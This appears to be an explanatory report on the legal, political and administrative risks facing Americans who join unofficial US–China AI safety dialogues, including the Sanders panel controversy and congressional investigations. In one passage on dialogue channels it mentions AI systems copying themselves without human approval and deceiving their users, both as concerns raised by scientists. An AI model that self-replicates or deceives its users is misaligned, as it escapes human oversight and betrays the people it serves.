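# Political and legal risks for Americans who join unofficial AI talks with China

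## What unofficial US–China AI talks are and what an American participant does

Since at least 2019, small groups of Americans and Chinese have met in private to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry about systems escaping human control, terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, and software accidentally setting off a military crisis. The Americans are scientists, former officials and think-tank staff. They do not speak for the US government, and no federal statute forbids private citizens from attending such a meeting.

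Americans who attend can still get into trouble at home. A member of Congress may accuse them of helping a rival. A grant agency may ask who paid for the flight, and a prosecutor may ask on whose behalf they carried a proposal back to Washington. The risk depends on who the participant is and on the details of the trip, many of which look trivial at the time.

### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, private experts from rival countries meet unofficially, often with their governments' knowledge but without authority to negotiate. Meetings that serving officials also attend, in a private capacity, are called Track 1.5. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a sprawling network of Track II meetings, often run by think tanks or universities, that has accompanied official US–China diplomacy for decades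 and covered nuclear disarmament, climate change and AI.

Governments find these meetings useful because they can try out an idea there without committing to it. Beijing cut off talks between the two militaries in 2022, after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the American side used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took those ideas into formal negotiations. The two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the military talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in Track II meetings on military AI, credits years of such meetings for a 2024 agreement between the two leaders that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither is neutral, since Shanahan is a participant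 and Beran is about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues. Beran's account is still good evidence, because it is specific and she was in government at the time.

The same arrangement protects governments more than private participants. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast by two members of a long-running dialogue, R. David Edelman, a former US official, says that governments have "total deniability" over what comes out of the process. A professor who carries a proposal to Beijing, unlike a diplomat, has no government instructions to show. An official who welcomed the professor's notes last year has no duty to say so when someone in Congress asks.

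### From the invitation to the briefing

Most dialogues have two convenors, one in each country, and each assembles its own delegation, so an American think tank or non-profit usually invites the American participants. Other invitations come directly from China, for example from a university that wants foreign speakers at its annual forum. The difference matters because an investigator will later want to know who invited the American.

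The American convenor may pay for flights and hotels out of a foundation grant, or the participant's employer or the Chinese host may pay. Organisers' publications often don't say who paid. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), the published outcome of one Beijing round, lists the delegates with their employers but names no funder. *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), an account by three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, of their own trip to China, also names none. The omission isn't improper, but it means that outsiders cannot check who paid, which matters for several of the legal questions. A participant who never asked may not know either.

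The trips are short. The National Committee's round lasted four days in Beijing, and Kelly and colleagues spent six days in two cities. Some dialogues meet in third countries, so the Americans don't have to travel to China, but they have the same contact with Chinese institutions.

The sessions are closed and off the record. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that participants can speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Kelly and colleagues report that some of their most substantive conversations took place outside the sessions, in hallways, over meals and in side meetings, with officials and industry representatives as well as researchers. Confidentiality also creates a risk for American participants, because there is no public transcript to settle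 the matter if someone later alleges that they gave away sensitive technology or took direction from a Chinese official.

Some dialogues produce no document, while others produce a joint statement, recommendations to both governments or, in one case, a glossary. Participants then go home and tell people in government what they heard. They may brief the White House, a federal department or the staff of a congressional committee. According to Edelman's account for Brookings, officials want these briefings because they have no time to hold "100-hour dialogues" of their own and rely on outside experts to scope out directions. In giving a briefing, a participant moves from talking with people abroad to trying to inform, and perhaps influence, American policy.

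### The main channels

The longest-running AI channel is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Edelman and Ryan Hass, who both take part for Brookings, spoke in July 2026 of seven years of talks on AI and national security. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that made a lot of progress at once. The best-known product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, dates the launch of the talks to October 2019, counts twelve rounds, and names two private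 funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. A student essay is weak evidence of how a major dialogue is funded, but if Li is right, neither government pays for it, which would remove one reason to attack it.

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which scientists are the main participants. China Focus lists five sessions since October 2023, held at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants signed a statement naming five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai session in July 2025, which the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted, addressed AI systems that deceive their users. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest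 prize, attended. Li does not say who paid for these sessions, but reports that private philanthropy, including the foundation Open Philanthropy, pays for most of the American side of such work. Working researchers take on more in this channel than in any other, because they put their names to technical claims and policy demands alongside Chinese colleagues.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit, runs a broader dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025 and covered semiconductors, AI and wireless networks. Dennis Blair, a former US Director of National Intelligence, led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation included Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who is also the Brookings group's counterpart. The delegations issued what they called a consensus agreement, which urges both countries to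 set up a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" among leading laboratories and safety experts, to make their methods of testing AI models compatible, and to agree not to launch cyber-attacks on each other's AI data centres.

Few in Washington would object to compatible safety tests, but other parts of the National Committee's text are harder to defend there. It recommends a process for taking companies and technologies off export-control lists, easier visas for Chinese scholars of semiconductors and AI, and joint projects in the United States with Chinese battery and robotics firms. These ideas may be sound, but they are also what the Chinese government would like to see. Because the document names the American delegates without recording who argued for what, a hostile reader can attribute every recommendation to each of them.

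The trip that Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren made in spring 2026 was looser than any of these. They arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later, having spoken at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. They spoke about loss of control of AI, and Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting its early warning signs. All three work for American organisations. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the staff of the National Security Council. Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Elmgren is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Kelly's and Beall's careers make it hard to portray them as naive about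 China. In their published account, the three also take care to stress that they did not go as government representatives and that they "made the American case". That account is the trip's only output so far, though they planned to return for a conference in Shanghai in July.

### Where the official talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have held few official (Track I) talks on AI. They met once in May 2024 to discuss AI risks and, according to the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, did not formally discuss the subject again for two years. Hass calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" because each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda. During that gap, the National Committee's delegates said Track II was often "the only functioning venue" for serious exchange.

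That changed in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with President Xi to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted a meeting during the September trade talks as the first session of this dialogue. At the White House later that month, the presidents agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to the American summary quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the exchange was still pending on 17 November and that no public statement said who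 would staff the incident channel.

Two days later the presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention that agreement. The presidents' fourth meeting of the year is due in Miami in mid-December.

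The summits make it harder to call private participants disloyal for discussing AI with China, because the president has put the subject on the agenda. Bessent also chose the National Committee, which organises Track II talks, as the audience for his 10 November speech on the new dialogue. But the presidents' agreement to talk does not exempt professors or think-tank researchers from any law, and the political mood can change before a grant runs out.

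### Who has most to lose

Exposure, in what follows, means the chance that taking part in a dialogue leads to legal, financial, professional or reputational harm. It comes in four kinds:

- Criminal exposure is the chance that the Justice Department prosecutes, with prison as a possible result, for example over a lie on a federal grant form.
- Civil exposure is the chance that the government sues for money or a court order, as when it tries to recover grant funds that someone obtained through a false statement.
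- Administrative exposure covers what an agency or employer can do without going to court first, such as suspending a grant, revoking a security clearance, refusing a visa or dismissing an employee.
- Political exposure requires no breach of any rule: a letter from a committee chair will do, or public accusations like those over the panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Chinese scientists in April 2026.

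The burden of proof drops sharply from the top of that list to the bottom. A prosecutor must prove guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff must usually show only that a claim is more likely true than not. An agency often needs only its own reasoned judgement, and a politician needs no proof at all. The most serious harms are therefore the hardest to inflict, but a participant who has broken no law may still lose a grant or a job.

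Federally funded professors are among the most exposed participants. They must tell the government about foreign support, and their laboratories depend on winning the next grant. Their universities also depend on federal money and may rather let a professor go than defend a trip. Researchers at AI companies face a different risk because they may know trade secrets or export-controlled technology, and a frank answer to a technical question could count as an export.

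People with security clearances must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. Under federal guidelines, officials are to resolve doubts in favour of national security, which in practice means against the employee. Non-citizens can lose the right to live in the United States, sometimes through a decision made at an airport. Chinese-born scientists, including long-time American citizens, tend to have relatives, former classmates and past appointments in China, and an investigator can treat each of these as a tie to China. Many people belong to more than one of these groups.

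Many of the publicly known participants are retired officials and think-tank staff, who seldom hold research grants, though a former official may still hold a clearance. Of the eight Americans the National Committee lists for October 2025, six came from business, consulting, a trade association or the committee itself. The other two gave a university as their employer, and none came from an AI laboratory. A dialogue about trade and chips would attract such a group anyway, so the list is weak evidence about whether fear has kept scientists away.

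### A professor goes to Shanghai

A hypothetical case helps show how the rules apply. A professor at an American public university holds a grant from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. A Chinese university pays $4,000 for her travel to a three-day closed meeting in Shanghai. She signs a joint statement there and later briefs Senate staff on it.

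This sequence is ordinary for Track II, and no step in it is a crime in itself, but each step raises a different question. The $4,000 is support from a foreign institution, which her university or the foundation may require her to report. Because the three days of meetings are closed, she has only her own notes to rely on if anyone asks what technical matters she discussed. The statement has her name on it, so a critic can quote it against her. The Senate briefing raises the question of whether she was speaking for herself or for the people who had paid her fare, and the answer could change if her hosts had asked her to go.

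## Political attacks on AI safety meetings with Chinese scientists

Of the four kinds of exposure, political exposure has the best-documented recent case. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, held a panel at the US Capitol at which two American scientists discussed the dangers of AI with two Chinese experts. A sitting senator convened the panel and anyone could watch, so it wasn't a Track II dialogue. But it covered the same subject as the closed meetings, and critics objected on grounds that would apply to most of those meetings too. Six weeks later another senator cited the panel in a letter asking the Justice Department for an investigation.

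### The panel of 29 April

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a livestream of about 75 minutes. The Americans were Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from China. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that congressional staff and progressive activists made up most of the audience in the room.

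Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript of the event, so readers can check critics' later claims against it. The two Americans were more alarmed than the Chinese researchers. Tegmark put the chance that unregulated AI ends civilisation at well over 20%, and wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as sandwich shops must. Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acts. He said the world urgently needed to slow down, and complained that the US government had never seriously asked China to help stop the race.

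Zeng agreed that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every task) safe, and mentioned a public call to stop it that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported. But he disagreed with Krueger's gloomier forecast and said he was not against powerful AI as such. Xue said international efforts on AI risk were fragmented, described Chinese regulation mostly favourably, and called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together on safety standards and protocols. Neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centres or export controls.

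### The first round of criticism

Much of the criticism came before the event began. Two days earlier, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that Sanders wanted to hand China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Fox News quoted Harrigan and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who made the most careful argument. Sobolik said that he respected Sanders's worries about AI, though he thought them overstated, and that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with a foreign adversary.

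Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders in a post of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In a longer version, reproduced in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, he likened this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir, told Stoll it was hard to tell whether the American left was on China's side or merely naive.

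Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, made the most serious charge, calling Sanders a threat to national security in remarks on Fox Business. This account comes from *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News that does not quote him directly. According to the summary, nobody had publicly found any breach of intelligence.

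These critics had only a title and a guest list, so they were objecting to the meeting itself. They criticized Sanders and the two Chinese experts. Fox News mentioned Tegmark only as a speaker and as the source for what the event would cover.

More criticism followed, some of it from outside the conservative press. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of AI cooperation a dangerous fantasy. In mid-May, Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) linked the Chinese guests with Sanders's campaign against data centres and questioned "whose side he's really on", which is about as close as any critic came to directly accusing him of disloyalty.

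Sanders had responded that day, telling reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. He added that competition with China did not rule out cooperating to make AI safe, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

### How the panel reached the Justice Department

The panel was more useful to Sanders's opponents because in March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal freeze on building AI data centres until Congress passed wider regulation. Even some Democrats disliked the bill, and Senator Mark Warner called it "idiocy" that would give China an edge. Shortly before the event, the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* discussed the panel alongside Chinese state media coverage of American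 data centres.

On 18 May a Washington think tank turned this association into a long argument. Sam Lyman, its head of research, opens the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) with the panel, describes Xue and Zeng as "Chinese government affiliates", and calls the event the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. He accuses three groups of running or funding that campaign:

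- Chinese and Russian state media, for stories aimed at Americans about the cost of data centres.
- Non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, for publishing material against American AI infrastructure and export controls that matches Beijing's line.
- The charities of two foreign billionaires, Hansjörg Wyss of Switzerland and Alan Parker of Britain, for giving money to groups that oppose data centres.

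Lyman does not name Tegmark or Krueger. He also does not show that money from any of these sources paid for the panel or reached anyone on it.

Lyman openly states that the Institute has an interest in the outcome. It promotes Bitcoin and has argued for two years that American leadership in computing infrastructure, including for AI, is essential to national security. A freeze on data centres would undermine that position. Lyman used to direct public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and then worked as a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, who had attacked the panel three weeks earlier. These interests and ties don't make his facts wrong, and anyone can check many of them in tax filings and published grant lists.

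Lyman is less reliable on the panel, where two mistakes make it look like part of the campaign. He writes that Xue criticised American chip controls on Chinese state television "less than three months" before sitting on the panel, but by his own dates the interview was in February 2025, fourteen months before. He also writes that Xue repeated this position at the Capitol, which the transcript contradicts.

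Lyman's funding evidence is also weaker than it first appears. His headline figure is more than $2 billion in foreign-linked giving to American advocacy groups, but much of that was for climate work. For groups that actively oppose data centres, he cites a separate count of about $39 million across twelve organisations. Near the end, he leaves open whether the three groups coordinate. Samm Sacks, who takes part in AI dialogues in China, told Semafor that Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments Americans were already having, according to Domino Theory.

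Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, relied on Lyman when he wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche on 10 June. In the letter, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), he accuses a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" of trying to manipulate American opinion on data centres. He names two Americans, Singham and Sanders, and says Sanders hosted a panel with two unnamed "Chinese government affiliates". He identifies one only as a professor from Tsinghua, a university he calls central to China's effort to put civilian research to military use.

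Cotton also overstated the evidence for one of the claims. The allegation that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network comes from an Indian police charge sheet. Lyman first reports it as an allegation, but in his conclusion he writes that the payments "were judicially identified" as Chinese. Cotton, in his letter, presents it as something that "various investigations have found."

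Cotton ended his letter by asking for a full investigation "into these matters", and he copied the director of the CIA. Read literally, "these matters" include the panel, so an investigator who took up the request could ask Tegmark and Krueger how the Chinese guests came to be invited. The Justice Department has no duty to act on a senator's letter, however, and its known investigation concerns alleged financial crimes by Singham, not the panel. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, reported on 29 June that a grand jury in Manhattan was examining the allegations. She cited anonymous sources and connected the case to Fox News reporting from March rather than to Cotton.

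In the next letter, dated 21 July, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans wrote to Blanche about foreign-linked groups that try to influence policy on AI infrastructure. They cite Lyman's work and an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations, and they name Singham and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party (Representative Gooden's office, 2026). They do not mention the panel or name Sanders, Tegmark, Krueger or either Chinese expert.

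One of their requests still matters to people who organise dialogues. They want the department to examine whether any organisation engaged in "public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who do certain political work for foreign interests to register with the government. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations could fall within that wording, because the text it published after its Beijing round recommends a way to take companies off export-control lists. Being covered by the letter's wording is far from having to register, but it could lead someone to start asking questions.

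### Were Chinese officials telling Americans to slow down?

The critics were right that both Chinese experts hold state posts. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry backs, and Zeng is a member. Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post attached to China's cabinet. *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026*, from the University of Hong Kong, lists both of Xue's posts in his biography, along with an adjunct professorship at Carnegie Mellon University and a fellowship at the Brookings Institution. Both men also appear often in Chinese state media. Some critics called them "officials", which overstates their position because they advise the government rather than run a department. A listener could still reasonably doubt that either would criticise Beijing in public.

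The event also had some publicity value for the Chinese side. A week later, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, described the evening as a "joint warning" by scholars of both countries, although the panel had issued no statement. It also credited Xue, who heads the institute, with proposals for mutual recognition of standards and shared risk monitoring, which were more specific than what he said that evening. Americans who join such panels cannot control how the Chinese side later describes the event.

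These positions were all public. Sanders introduced Xue as chair of the national committee and Zeng as a member. He left out Xue's State Council post, but Xue's public biographies list it, including the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan*. It would have been better to mention the post at the event, because omitting it gave critics something to reveal. Still, influence operations usually depend on hiding who is speaking, and Sanders disclosed most of the speakers' official roles in his opening remarks.

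The second half of the charge, that the Chinese guests were advising Americans to slow down, is much weaker. Lyman writes that Sanders had invited them "to advise the United States on slowing its own AI buildout". In the transcript, Krueger gives that advice most plainly. Zeng objected to building superintelligence before anyone can control it, and he did not limit his objection to American companies. Xue asked for cooperation on safety and help for poorer countries, and never asked the United States to build less. Sanders had already proposed the freeze on data centres in his own bill a month earlier.

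A fairer complaint concerns Xue's claim that there is no US–China race. Americans who believed it might feel less urgency about keeping their lead, which would suit China as it tries to catch up. That is a reason to discount the claim, which Tegmark or Krueger could have challenged, though neither did. But it is a weak reason for refusing to hear Xue, because a Chinese expert with no official ties would be easier to trust but would know less about what Beijing might accept.

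Another problem with the charge is that it would rule out nearly every serious dialogue. Tsinghua is the Chinese partner in the Brookings talks, and a Tsinghua scholar was in the Chinese delegation that met the National Committee in October 2025. Americans join these meetings because their counterparts can pass messages to the Chinese government.

The president himself was also preparing to discuss AI with China. Sanders mentioned press reports of this during the panel, and two weeks later Bessent was in Beijing for the summit. Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Lyman concedes that the two governments may one day need to negotiate on AI safety.

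Bessent's two positions are compatible. In April he objected to foreigners advising Congress on domestic regulation, and he later argued in Beijing that the Chinese wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. Many diplomats would agree that governments should do the negotiating. After May, though, it became hard to argue that discussing AI safety with Chinese experts was disloyal in itself. The remaining disagreement is over who may hold these discussions. Sanders's reply about Trump and Xi doesn't fully address this, because a president has authority to deal with China that a scientist lacks.

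### Support in Congress for talking

Some members of Congress want more of these talks. On 18 September, Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs and 26 colleagues urged Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to begin a sustained dialogue with China on AI risks. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists four aims: shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers.

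The last of these helps a scientist under attack, who can now point to 29 House members who asked for such contact. But all 29 are Democrats, and at the time their party controlled neither the White House nor the committee on which Meeks is the senior Democrat. In June, the committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, had cast China as the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The letter also doesn't protect a scientist from an investigation or the loss of a grant.

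Republican support is harder to find outside the administration. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have proposed restrictions on AI, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, has called it one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Yet in the spring Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on the risk. Tegmark appeared on Bannon's podcast on the same day as the Sanders panel, so some on the right were clearly willing to hear him talk about AI, and the objections were to discussing it with Chinese experts.

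The easiest position for a Republican to take is probably that of Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that seeks support among conservatives. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, he calls the Chinese Communist Party an adversary and says that the US government must talk to China from a position of strength. That position leaves room for official talks, and perhaps for retired generals and FBI agents who say they went to make the American case, but less room for a professor who thinks that both countries should stop.

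### Why closed dialogues attract less fire

Lyman, Cotton and Gooden do not mention any Track II dialogues, although the National Committee's recommendation on export controls is closer to what Lyman complains about than anything Xue or Zeng said at the Capitol. Part of the explanation is that Sanders advertised his event, which gave critics days to prepare, while the public often learns of a closed round of talks only when the organisers publish something. The livestream also gave critics names and quotations, and the location at the Capitol let them say that China had been given a Senate platform.

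Robert Wright, a writer who favours cooperation with China on AI, argues in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* that Sanders's involvement also drew attacks from his existing opponents. He says Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, spread posts accusing Sanders of catering to the Chinese Communist Party. Leading the Future, a political fund, backs the group. The fund's own backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen's investment firm and Lonsdale. Wright thinks that spending money to portray AI's critics as unpatriotic discourages both regulation at home and agreements abroad.

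Wright can document the funding and the posts, but he infers the motive, and many people in Washington distrust the Chinese government without any financial incentive. He also concedes that the term "McCarthyism" fits only partly, since Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired and Wright expects nothing like the Hollywood blacklists. He worries more that Americans of Chinese ancestry may hesitate to take a public position on AI if critics treat contact with China as a sign of disloyalty.

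A closed dialogue threatens fewer interests. Nobody is using it to promote a bill, and its American members report to officials who often want the information and have no reason to embarrass them. Even Sanders's next event was private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that a bipartisan briefing for senators was set for 16 September. None of the three speakers Stan named was from China. One was Tegmark, so the attacks in April had evidently not made him unwelcome in the Senate.

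Privacy protects participants only until it is lost, and afterwards it can look suspicious, especially to the congressional committees that have begun investigating exchange groups and universities. The professor who went to Shanghai gave up some of her privacy when she signed a joint statement. If a senator quoted that statement in support of a bill to freeze data centres, the bill's opponents would oppose her too, and they would soon find out that a Chinese university had paid for her flight.

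## Congressional investigations of exchange groups and universities

Senator Cotton and Representative Gooden could only ask the Justice Department to investigate, because individual members of Congress cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Committees can compel both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The House Select Committee on China matters most for people who organise exchanges with China. Its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has written to groups that take Americans to China, universities with Chinese partners, and the agencies that fund them. The committee has no authority over legislation, but it can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025).

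### What a committee can demand

Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit primer* (2025), a guide for organisations under investigation, covers the tools below, which run from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Does it bind the recipient? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Public letter | No | Publicity and further letters |
| Document request or interview | No, but lying in an interview is a crime | A subpoena |
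| Referral to an agency | No, and the agency decides whether to act | An investigation under the agency's own powers |
| Hearing | Only if the committee subpoenas the witness | Public questioning under oath |
| Subpoena | Yes | A contempt vote |
| Contempt | Yes, once a court acts | A court order, a fine or prison |

A document request usually comes with a deadline, but an expert quoted by The Harvard Crimson said that committees cannot enforce these dates and often grant extensions. A recipient who refuses to comply risks a subpoena. The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* allows the chairman to issue one without a vote or the minority party's agreement. A recipient who cooperates can still be subpoenaed. In June 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Harvard over tuition costs, although the university said it had already produced thousands of pages (Harvard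 Magazine's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas Harvard Over Tuition Costs* (2025)).

A referral to a federal agency can harm a researcher more than a letter from a committee. IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* reports that in February 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the heads of the FBI and NASA about federally funded research with alleged Chinese links, including work under a NASA award. The professor who went to Shanghai could decline to answer a committee, but she could hardly ignore the National Science Foundation, which funds her laboratory.

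Under the Select Committee's rules, private witnesses at a hearing have to list payments and in-kind contributions that their main employers received from any "agent of a foreign adversary" in the past five years. That phrase covers any entity under the Chinese government's influence, which would probably include a state university. If the Shanghai hosts had paid the professor's fare through her own university, she would probably have to list the payment. The chairman decides whether to honour common-law privileges, such as the confidentiality of talks with a lawyer, though a witness can appeal to the full committee.

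The committee and then the full House must vote to hold someone in contempt for defying a subpoena. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, and the penalty is a fine and up to a year in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The House can also ask a court to order compliance. Congress has seldom used either route, as Garvey (2021) said in Congressional Research Service testimony to a House subcommittee. An exchange group is far more likely to receive a letter, and most letters do not lead to a hearing, according to lawyers quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

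### What answering costs

The letters have become common. By October 2026, USCNL (2025), which tracks congressional investigations of non-profits, had counted at least 85 in the Congress that began in January 2025, up from at least 43 in the previous Congress. Universities were targets in 21% of the investigative actions, and groups working on US–China relations were targets in 8%, or roughly a dozen. USCNL also found at least eight subpoenas. The only ones it links to China went to organisations that Neville Roy Singham, a businessman in Shanghai, allegedly supports.

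Responding to a congressional committee takes money and staff time even if the committee finds nothing unlawful. The law firm Covington (2026) advises organizations told to preserve documents to identify which employees hold relevant records, on which systems and for which years, all before they hand over any documents. They also need a lawyer who knows congressional practice. USCNL lists lost staff time, low morale and damage to reputation as further effects. A large university can manage these more easily than a non-profit with a handful of employees, although it also has more federal money at stake. In *Chinese Communist Party on Campus?*, its advice to universities, the law firm Jenner & Block warns of legal, financial and reputational consequences for those that respond badly.

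Loss of confidentiality may be the worst consequence for a closed dialogue. One lawyer told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that whatever a group turns over will probably become public. An organiser's notes could reveal that a Chinese participant criticised Beijing, and that person might then be in more danger than any of the Americans.

### The letter to Heartland China

The United States Heartland China Association is a non-profit that promotes farm exports and takes mayors and other local leaders to China. Its chairman, Bob Holden, is a former governor of Missouri, and its vice chair, Susan Thornton, worked for the State Department for almost three decades. In a letter on 16 April 2026, Moolenaar asked Holden for "verifiable assurances" that the association was not an unregistered agent of the Chinese Communist Party or government. Four days later, well before Holden's reply was due, Moolenaar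 publicised the letter in the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigates Heartland China Association* (2026).

The full letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) is mostly about Heartland China's partners. Moolenaar says several of them are part of the Party's united front work, its organised effort to influence people and institutions outside the Party, including abroad. The most important is the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries. The State Department said in 2020 that this group had the task of "co-opting subnational governments". Heartland China has repeatedly worked with it to bring American local officials to China.

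Moolenaar's best evidence concerns one of these trips, to a dialogue in Wuhan in October 2025. Citing a Chinese newspaper, he writes that the friendship association assigned Heartland China to find American mayors, lawmakers and experts to attend, and that Heartland China left this out of its own account. If the newspaper is right, an American group recruited delegates at the request of a Chinese state body, though the American convenors of AI dialogues also recruit delegates.

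Other items are weaker. Moolenaar lists ties to a state think tank, a body linked to China's agriculture ministry, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF). He also objects to a public seminar in 2021 that criticised the Justice Department's counterintelligence work, though Americans are free to make such criticisms whoever else takes part. Heartland China organised the seminar with a Chinese American group, and Moolenaar cites the *Daily Caller*, a conservative news site, for that group's alleged united front ties.

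From these partnerships Moolenaar infers that Chinese bodies "may" control, direct and fund the association's programmes, which may therefore violate FARA. He shows that the partners belong to or work with the Chinese state. He does not show that any of them paid the association, and apart from the newspaper report on Wuhan he cites no instruction. His four requests, due by 7 May, were meant to fill the gap:

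- A list of all programmes with Chinese organisations from 2021 to 2025, including the participants.
- Records of all contacts with local officials and with covered officials in the executive branch and Congress.
- All agreements with Chinese partners.
- Records showing all funding from China.

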